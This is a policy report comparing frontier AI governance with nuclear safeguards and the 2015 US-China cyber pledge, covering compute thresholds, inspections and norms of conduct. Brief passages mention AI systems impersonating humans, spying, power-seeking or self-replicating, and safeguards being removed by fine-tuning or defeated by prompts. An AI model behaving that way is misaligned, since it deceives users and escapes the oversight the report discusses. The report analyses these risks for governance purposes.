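# Governing Frontier AI: What Can Be Learned from Nuclear, Cyber, Maritime, Space and Biological Security Rules

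## Rules on capability and rules on behaviour

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, analysing images and carrying out tasks on a computer. These systems are useful to almost everyone, but they could also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Governments have already made rules for other technologies that are both useful and dangerous, including nuclear material, dangerous viruses and rockets, and much of the debate over AI is about which of those rules to copy. Some of them limit what a country or company may possess or build, while others permit the technology but limit what people do with it.

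The set of AI systems considered "frontier" changes from year to year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early discussion of how to define the term in law, applied it to highly capable models that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety. Under that definition, better defences can take a model out of the category, and more efficient training methods can bring cheaper models into it. A definition that a legislature fixes today may soon cover the wrong systems.

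### How companies build and release frontier AI

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first large stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chips and data centres are physical and expensive, which makes them the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear programme.

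Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or train it further and change its behaviour. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer cannot then recall the model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

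Private companies do nearly all of this work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 95 notable models in 2025. Industry alone produced 87 of them, and companies and universities together produced another five. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through a programming interface, the most common form of release. At the start of the nuclear age, by contrast, governments ran the laboratories and owned the weapons, so the parties that signed the treaties also controlled the technology.

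### Two kinds of rule

A security regime is a set of rules, institutions and habits that states or firms use to limit a danger they share. Its members need not trust one another. Perkovich's *No Losers* repeats a classic definition of arms control as "military cooperation between potential enemies", aimed at making war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for.

Capability rules govern what an actor may possess, build or be able to do. New START, for example, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the US and Russia, so a missile over the limit broke the treaty even if it was never launched. Behaviour rules govern what an actor does with a technology, whatever the technology can do. If two navies agree to hold no exercises in a disputed strait, each can keep all its ships and breaks the agreement only if it holds an exercise there.

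Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, use the contrast between rules on capability and rules on behaviour to argue for a new approach to arms control between the United States and China. They note that the old US-Russian treaties had largely collapsed and had never included China, and they doubt that AI suits the same kind of regulation. They propose informal declarations about military manoeuvres, deployments and other risky acts. They acknowledge that whoever decides which behaviour is responsible may do so in their own interest.

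Rules for AI often combine rules on capability with rules on behaviour. Lawmakers have often used compute as the trigger that brings an actor under a rule. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps), and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as testing or reporting, but does not bar a developer from building the model. The trigger therefore concerns capability, while most of the duties concern behaviour.

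Compute is also a rough trigger for regulation because it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cautions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how legislators drafted compute thresholds before the arrival of reasoning models, which gain ability by working through a problem at length before answering. Those thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. The paper favours regulating the company rather than the model.

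### The argument for norms of conduct

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that behaviour rules should come first. They were responding to people who had compared AI to nuclear technology, including UN secretary-general António Guterres, who had proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Klyman and Piliero start from the fact that AI is general-purpose. A nuclear programme has recognisable points at which peaceful work becomes weapons work. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has based agreements with nearly 50 countries on that distinction. Klyman and Piliero find no such distinction in AI. The system that helps a scientist synthesise a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin,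 and the one that drafts a company's emails could draft disinformation.

AI development is also dispersed. Firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so no government has a monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. AI is also easy to copy. Intelligence agencies can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but once a developer openly releases a model, very little can stop its spread. Users can cheaply remove the guardrails by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own data. Klyman and Piliero conclude that preventing the misuse or spread of a finished model will be "next to impossible".

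They then turn to places where states could not contain a technology and restrained its use anyway. The United States and China could not keep each other from acquiring cyber weapons, yet in 2015 they pledged not to steal intellectual property with them. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement restrains dangerous manoeuvres and leaves the ships alone, which in Klyman and Piliero's view has helped it to last as ships changed. The Outer Space Treaty lets states develop powerful capabilities but restricts where they may put nuclear weapons and military bases. AI policy, they argue, should likewise concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour. Their proposals are:

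- a joint US-Chinese statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations, meaning campaigns to sway opinion in another country;
- notice between states of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of large training runs;
- international responsibility of each state for what its AI companies do;
- risk assessments in secure facilities before a company deploys an advanced commercial system, on the pattern of research with lethal pathogens;
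- tiers for laboratories of concern, with separate agencies to authorise them and to shut them down;
- exchange of safety technology between rivals, as when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

Some of the rules on this list are not strictly behaviour rules. Tiers for laboratories would presumably depend on what a laboratory can make, and a duty to assess "advanced" systems needs a capability threshold. Training a frontier model takes chips that few countries can make, and when Klyman and Piliero wrote, the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's compute. They concede that a regime could therefore use chip controls to limit who builds the most advanced models, but they are pessimistic about what happens after somebody has built one.

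*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reaches a similar position. Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, it observes that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas an AI treaty may be out of date by the time negotiators finish it. It instead favours confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice, that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

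However, if AI is too widespread to contain, rules on behaviour must also restrain a large number of actors. A pledge between two governments restrains two parties that watch each other closely, but it does not directly restrain a criminal group running downloaded weights. Making states responsible for their companies would partly address this problem, but a state can supervise its large AI firms far more easily than it can supervise every user.

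Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, starts from the same diffusion of AI capability but reaches nearly the opposite policy. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, he takes the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced open-weight model at comparatively low cost, as proof that more actors can reach the frontier. He wants governments to focus on AI that lets people do things they previously couldn't, such as design a pathogen without scientific training. His remedies include supervised access to biological design tools and compute restrictions for high-risk applications, and he would leave familiar harms like deepfakes to existing law. Much of the disagreement stems from how much harm a single breach would do, since a norm that deters most offenders may be enough for disinformation but is a poor defence against an engineered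 epidemic.

### Which premises later events can test

Two years of evidence now bear on several of Klyman and Piliero's empirical premises. They wrote that many models one generation behind the cutting edge were free to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven. A capability rule that reached only closed developers would therefore delay the spread of a capability by roughly half a year,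 which is enough time to repair some software but far less than the decades of delay that nuclear controls achieved.

The record on copying is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As far as is publicly known, frontier weights have spread mainly because companies chose to publish them, and a law can set conditions on publication. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", is harder to govern because it can pass on some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. It cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a better model to learn from.

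The premise that development is dispersed has only partly held up. Companies still build almost everything, but Stanford HAI describes a frontier that is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba led its 2025 count with 19, 12 and 11 notable models, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This concentration supports the concession on chips. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation and methods for spreading training across many sites have made some projects less dependent on large central facilities.

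The precedents can also be tested against the historical record. A promise that states kept even when it hurt their interests would support the argument for norms much more than one they dropped as soon as it did.

### Whose behaviour

"Behaviour" in AI can mean the behaviour of states, of the companies and people who build or use AI, or of the AI system itself. The older security regimes were written for states, companies and people, who control equipment such as warships and centrifuges. But an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, can do things that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

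Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors distinguish unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable system behaviour in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The EU's restrictions on AI video surveillance limit use, while a requirement that an AI agent never spy through webcams, even to help fulfil a legitimate request, limits the system's behaviour. The two kinds of limit call for different enforcement because governments usually punish human misuse after the fact but can impose design requirements on a machine before anyone switches it on.

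*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the same distinction with impersonation. A user who directs a system to mimic a real person breaks a rule on use, while a system that claims to be human breaks a rule on system behaviour, whatever its instructions were. Since a system cannot sign a treaty or be deterred by a fine, the duty falls on its developer, who would have to show in advance that the system will stay within the limit. The post compares this to the safeguards that prevent reactor meltdowns and plane crashes, which come from safety engineering rather than arms control.

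Developers are far from able to meet such a duty. According to the post, they probably cannot prove that present language models will not cross a given line, because the models' workings are opaque and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Some of the lines are also vague. "Power-seeking" is hard to distinguish from ordinary efficiency, whereas self-replication involves identifiable actions that a tester can look for. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, nonetheless asks governments for an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026.

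Klyman and Piliero's norms address states and companies. They cover a system's autonomous behaviour only indirectly, through incident notices, risk assessments and a state's responsibility for a catastrophic system.

### Judging a comparison

Klyman and Piliero mention that Cambridge researchers have suggested 55 analogies for AI, and they do not claim that cyberspace or the sea is the right model. The list, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, includes a brain, an alien, a judge, the new electricity, a pollutant and nuclear weapons. The choice among them affects policy. Calling AI a product brings product-safety law to mind, while "strategic asset" suggests races between states. The list also includes "frontier", which suggests lawless territory. Matthijs Maas, who produced the survey at the institute, holds that none of the terms is strictly right or wrong, according to The Regulatory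 Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* (2024). However, some fit a given purpose better than others, and five questions help to sort them.

1. What does the rule restrict? It may be an object that inspectors can count, an ability that they have to test for, or an act.
2. Whom does it bind? A treaty binds states, and most frontier AI belongs to companies.
3. Can others see a breach? This covers verification, which means checking by agreed means whether the parties keep the rule, and attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with past arms control, is gloomy here: developers can copy weights instantly and conceal training runs, and testing for a dangerous ability requires building the system that has it.
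4. Why would the parties comply? The same paper notes that chemical and biological weapons carry a strong taboo and that armies have conventional substitutes for most of their uses. It sees no comparable slack in AI, where military and commercial motives both push forward. Theories of why arms control works differ mainly over this question.
5. What follows a breach? The answer may be inspection, sanctions, compensation, retaliation in kind or nothing at all.

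The proposed US-Chinese statement on influence operations would restrict an act and bind two governments. Each might comply to spare its own public from the other's campaigns. But a government can run such a campaign through contractors and false accounts, so attribution would be slow and open to dispute. Klyman and Piliero also propose no penalty for a breach.

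## Nuclear safeguards: controlling materials and capability

Nuclear arms control has the oldest and most elaborate rules for limiting capability. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make, so since the 1940s governments have tried to control the weapon by controlling the material. Many proposals for limiting who may build frontier AI borrow from this system, usually by controlling computer chips instead of uranium.

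### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States put the first proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946. It went much further than the present rules. Countries would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

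*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

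The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries get them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

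In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchanging equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspections cover the material. Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on all this only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

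### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promises. These checks, called safeguards, start with a declaration in which a state reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, including new ones as soon as it decides to build them.

Inspectors then compare a facility's books with the state's reports and check that the material is there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. The IAEA likens this to auditing a bank. Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-proof seals, cameras and almost 300 unattended monitoring systems, some of which send data to Vienna.

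The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways a state can try to cheat. The state can falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are present. It can also remove a little material at a time, so that each loss looks like the small discrepancies that arise at any plant handling material in bulk.

The agency judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235), 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

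The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into weapon parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form would take seven to ten days, and pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks. Material inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors have to visit more often when the material could be converted more quickly.

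The significant quantity is partly a political number. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded.

### A failure in Iraq and a success in North Korea

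Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and later ran a secret weapons programme, which was discovered in 1991 after the Gulf War. Inspectors had been visiting its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). An agency veteran interviewed by PNNL, a US government laboratory, adds that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between the April and November visits. He argues that the agency did not fail, because much of the activity took place where it had no access. The safeguards system nonetheless missed a weapons programme, because inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but did little to check whether it was complete.

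The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. States that adopt it report on their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. As the IAEA explains, inspectors can then enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere, since traces of material can reveal undeclared work. Many states have adopted the protocol, but evaluating each one takes time. In a 2026 statement, the European Union noted that the agency had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, and was still evaluating 63 others with the protocol in force.

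IAEA inspectors found within months that North Korea's first declaration, submitted in May 1992, was false. The agency analysed samples of the country's nuclear waste, in which the proportions of isotopes depend on how the operator irradiated and processed the fuel. The proportions did not match the plutonium that North Korea had declared. The IAEA concluded that some undeclared plutonium should exist, though it could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms. According to the IAEA's history of the case, it then asked to see two sites that appeared to store waste, and North Korea refused. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments more than a decade of warning, but those governments did not stop the programme.

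### The treaty after its 2026 review

The parties to the NPT usually meet every five years to review it. In spring 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks but failed to agree on a final document, the third failure in a row. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the deadlock largely to a line declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, while Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty remains in force because its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, and the next review is due in 2031.

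A more immediate problem is that inspectors have lost track of material in Iran, which has not let them into the sites bombed in June 2025 since the strikes. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stockpile they can no longer verify at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that level, the stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by November 2026 inspectors had not checked it for 17 months. In January the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access, the agency could not rule out that material had gone missing.

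Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, but that it will resume them when conditions permit. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported growing calls to reconsider membership of the treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. According to Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, an Iranian member of parliament has announced that withdrawal bills are already registered in parliament. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

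### Proposals to treat AI like nuclear technology

The best-known proposal is for an international AI inspectorate similar to the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023, and Guterres has made a similar proposal. However, the IAEA verifies commitments that states have made in a treaty, and states would have to make commitments on AI before an agency could verify them. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz also reviews, return to the Baruch Plan's more radical idea of international control over the technology itself. They concede that this has no modern precedent and would require states to give up much of their sovereignty.

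Other proposals treat chips like fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Sastry and colleagues (2024) focus on the supply chain for advanced computing hardware, where a government can control the hardware before anyone trains a model with it.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a bargain of access in return for restraint. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. In O'Keefe's plan, member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that do not join.

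The appeal of such an offer depends on what outsiders can get without it. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only about four months, so access to a closed model is a modest reward for giving something up. A supply of chips would be worth more, because a country needs them to run any model at scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, which is also a long-standing complaint about the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a wide agreement is possible until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable AI balance would be.

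Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose deterrence instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the threat of mutual nuclear destruction, a state that tried to dominate through superhuman AI would expect its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure. This would be hard to combine with inspections, because declaring a data centre to an international agency reveals to potential attackers where it is and what it contains. An attack can also end inspections, as when Iran shut inspectors out of its nuclear sites after they were bombed.

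### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A compute threshold for AI, like the significant quantity for uranium, sets the amount that deserves attention. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the revoked US executive order, and each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of a leading AI chip from 2023, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

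- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4×10¹⁴ operations per second = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer would cross the threshold by running 10,000 chips for about 290 days, 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth as high, so 2,900 chips would reach it in 100 days.

If chips become twice as fast, training the same model takes half as many, so a rule that counted chips would soon be out of date. Faster chips would not affect a rule that counts operations, but regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods became more efficient. By contrast, experts may disagree about whether the threshold for plutonium should be 4 or 8 kilograms, but the physics behind it has not changed since 1968.

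### What an inspector could see

An installation of 29,000 chips is hard to hide. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts. Satellites can pick out large buildings with cooling equipment and power lines. Inside, an inspector could account for the chips much as inspectors account for uranium, by counting them, comparing their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and putting seals on idle machines.

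It would be much harder to establish what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. If a company declared a data centre of 100,000 chips for serving customers but secretly used a tenth of them for training, it would cross the threshold in about 290 days. An inspector who counted the chips at any point would find none missing, so the kind of accounting that reveals a shortfall when uranium is diverted would not detect the diverted computing time.

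An inspector would need records of the computing work itself, and some way to know that the operator had not falsified them. Tamper-resistant hardware that logs each chip's use might provide this. Companies would worry that the logs could expose their methods or their customers' data, and governments would worry more if the site also did military work. A site with 100,000 chips can finish a training run in 29 days, so inspectors who visited twice a year, as they did in Iraq, could miss it entirely. Developers can also spread training over several sites, each of which looks too small to matter.

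The North Korean case suggests another check: comparing a model's capability with its declared training. A model far more capable than that training could explain would be a warning sign, much as the waste was, but a weaker one, because the developer could plausibly answer that it had found a more efficient method.

### How well the comparison fits

The comparison between nuclear and AI controls is strongest for hardware. The dominance of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, gives governments a narrower point of control than the nuclear supply chain ever did. A condition on chip exports would work much like the NPT's rule for exporters. Training sites are also large. As long as a developer doesn't release its model's weights, a rule that binds the developer covers everyone who uses the model.

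The nuclear analogy is weaker on the distinction between civilian and military work. The reactor at Bushehr in Iran runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so inspectors can learn a good deal about what a state could do with the material by measuring its enrichment. Klyman and Piliero object that AI has no equivalent measure. Defenders of capability rules can answer that a threshold doesn't need one, because a government could require testing and security for every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose.

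But that answer requires the leading powers to open their own most sensitive sites, which the nuclear regime has never made them do. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only under voluntary offers, and only at selected facilities. Safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, and in the United States those developers are private companies. In that respect, inspections of commercial factories under the chemical weapons ban are a closer precedent.

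Another difference is that model weights are easy to copy, so stealing them does not leave a shortfall as stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium would. Defenders of the comparison reply that controls should therefore come early, while a model still requires a large site and scarce chips, because rules on its use may come too late. This argument is convincing for models that developers keep closed and secure, but weak for those a company has already published.

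### Capability gained after training

A training threshold also assumes that a model's abilities are largely settled when training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position*. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They criticise rules that depend on abilities measured before release and describe three sources of further gains in ability.

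**Inference gain** comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or combine many attempts at an answer. With one such technique, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text a model processes.

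**Systems gain** comes from a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools or coordinates several copies of it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. A good scaffold is cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy it once its design is known.

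**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. With such a gain, a model trained with 10²³ operations could match one trained at the 10²⁶ threshold. By the same arithmetic, training the smaller model takes 100 days on 29 chips, which would fit in a single room. This is presumably an extreme case, confined to the tasks the data covered.

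Defenders of thresholds can reply that the underlying model may still be the main limit on what people can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level rules remain useful and want to supplement them. They also observe that complex scaffolds can gain more from a stronger model, which is a reason to keep monitoring the strongest models. Large-scale inference also takes many chips, so an agency that tracked chips and cloud services could detect some of what a training threshold misses. Goemans and colleagues do not count chip export controls among the model-level rules they criticise.

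Regulators could also be as pessimistic as nuclear inspectors, who assume that a state has already prepared everything except the nuclear material. Goemans and colleagues describe a similar shift among AI developers, who increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A threshold set on that basis would include a margin for later improvements, but it would also cover many more harmless models.

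### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Countries have also tried to make a rival's weapons safer without reducing their number. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until an operator enters the right code. Later designs also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock protects against thieves and officers acting without orders. It doesn't increase the weapon's range or explosive power, so a country can benefit when its rival's weapons have these locks too.

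Ding (2024) compared cases in which the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, along with cases in which cooperation failed. As Hatz summarises the study, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. More complex technologies required engineers to work together closely, and each side risked revealing sensitive information. For example, one government can recommend coded locks for nuclear weapons to another without revealing anything sensitive, but helping to fit one means learning how the other's warhead works. The recipient may also suspect that the lock contains a hidden way to disable its weapons.

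Ding draws lessons from this history for proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". By the same reasoning, a laboratory could safely share a test for dangerous behaviour or a description of an accident with a foreign competitor, but it would find it much harder to share a safety method that depended on how it trains its models. Anyone who holds a model's weights may be able to remove a software lock, as with other safeguards. A chip that would not run without an authorisation code would be more robust, but a country would have to trust that a foreign manufacturer had not kept a way to switch it off.

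Safety technology can also change how its recipient behaves. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled competition between AI developers and found that investment in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. A government that shared a safety method with a close rival would therefore have reason to ask for a commitment on deployment in return.

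## Cyber agreements: a two-country pledge and a UN code of conduct

A skilled person with a laptop can break into a company's network from another continent, and hacking needs no rare material like uranium that inspectors could count. Governments that want to limit hacking have mostly tried to agree on which acts are off limits. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states.

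Klyman and Piliero offer the Obama-Xi pledge as a precedent for AI. It is one of the few behaviour rules that can be tested against figures, because private security companies were tracking Chinese break-ins long before the two presidents met.

### What the pledge covered

The presidents announced the pledge in Washington on 25 September 2015. Each government published the same negotiated wording separately, rather than in a joint statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015). They pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantage to companies or commercial sectors".

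Hacking therefore broke the pledge only if a government carried it out or knowingly supported it, the hackers stole intellectual property or confidential business information, and the purpose was commercial. A criminal gang that stole a drug formula for itself would not have broken the pledge. A spy agency that copied a defence contractor's aircraft plans for military purposes would not have broken it either.

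The pledge did not cover ordinary political espionage. Hackers had recently taken the data of 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the US government's staff records. *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, a review by Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, says the Obama administration carefully distinguished this kind of spying from industrial theft. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, even expressed a kind of admiration for the hackers.

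The United States had drawn this distinction, and China appeared to accept it for the first time. Days earlier, in Seattle, Xi had described both commercial theft and the hacking of government networks as crimes. The pledge also required little change from the United States, by its own account. In the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama says that his government does not engage in cyber espionage for commercial gain.

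The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, review the quality of the answers twice a year and set up a hotline. *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, reproduces a further promise to curb malicious activity coming from their own territory. The agreement included no inspections and no penalty for a breach.

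### The threat of sanctions

The United States had also prepared a penalty for cyberattacks. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which later became part of FireEye, publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers from that unit. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) says this was the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets.

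By late summer, newspapers were reporting that the White House was about to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* describes how Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate an agreement. The threat of sanctions gave China an immediate reason to sign, but such a threat works only while the other side believes it.

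### FireEye's count

In June 2016 FireEye published the main evidence on whether China had complied. It reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected US targets and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries and territories.

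FireEye also charted how many compromises were active each month. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* gives the first and last figures in the series, and an article by a FireEye analyst in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, gives approximate figures for the years between.

| Date | Active compromises | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | about 60 | Mandiant publishes its report on Unit 61398 |
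| Early 2015 | just over 30 | The US has indicted five army officers |
| September 2015 | about 24 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| May 2016 | under 10 | The pledge is eight months old |

The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so a break-in that lasted several months must count in each month. The decline could therefore have happened because hackers broke in less often or because victims found and expelled them sooner.

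The hacking continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to send them out. Three others entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data.

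### How much the pledge explains

Most of the decline came before the pledge. The count fell by at least 50 between February 2013 and May 2016, and about 36 of that drop (roughly 70%) had happened by September 2015. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, and concludes that the agreement was one point in a longer series of changes.

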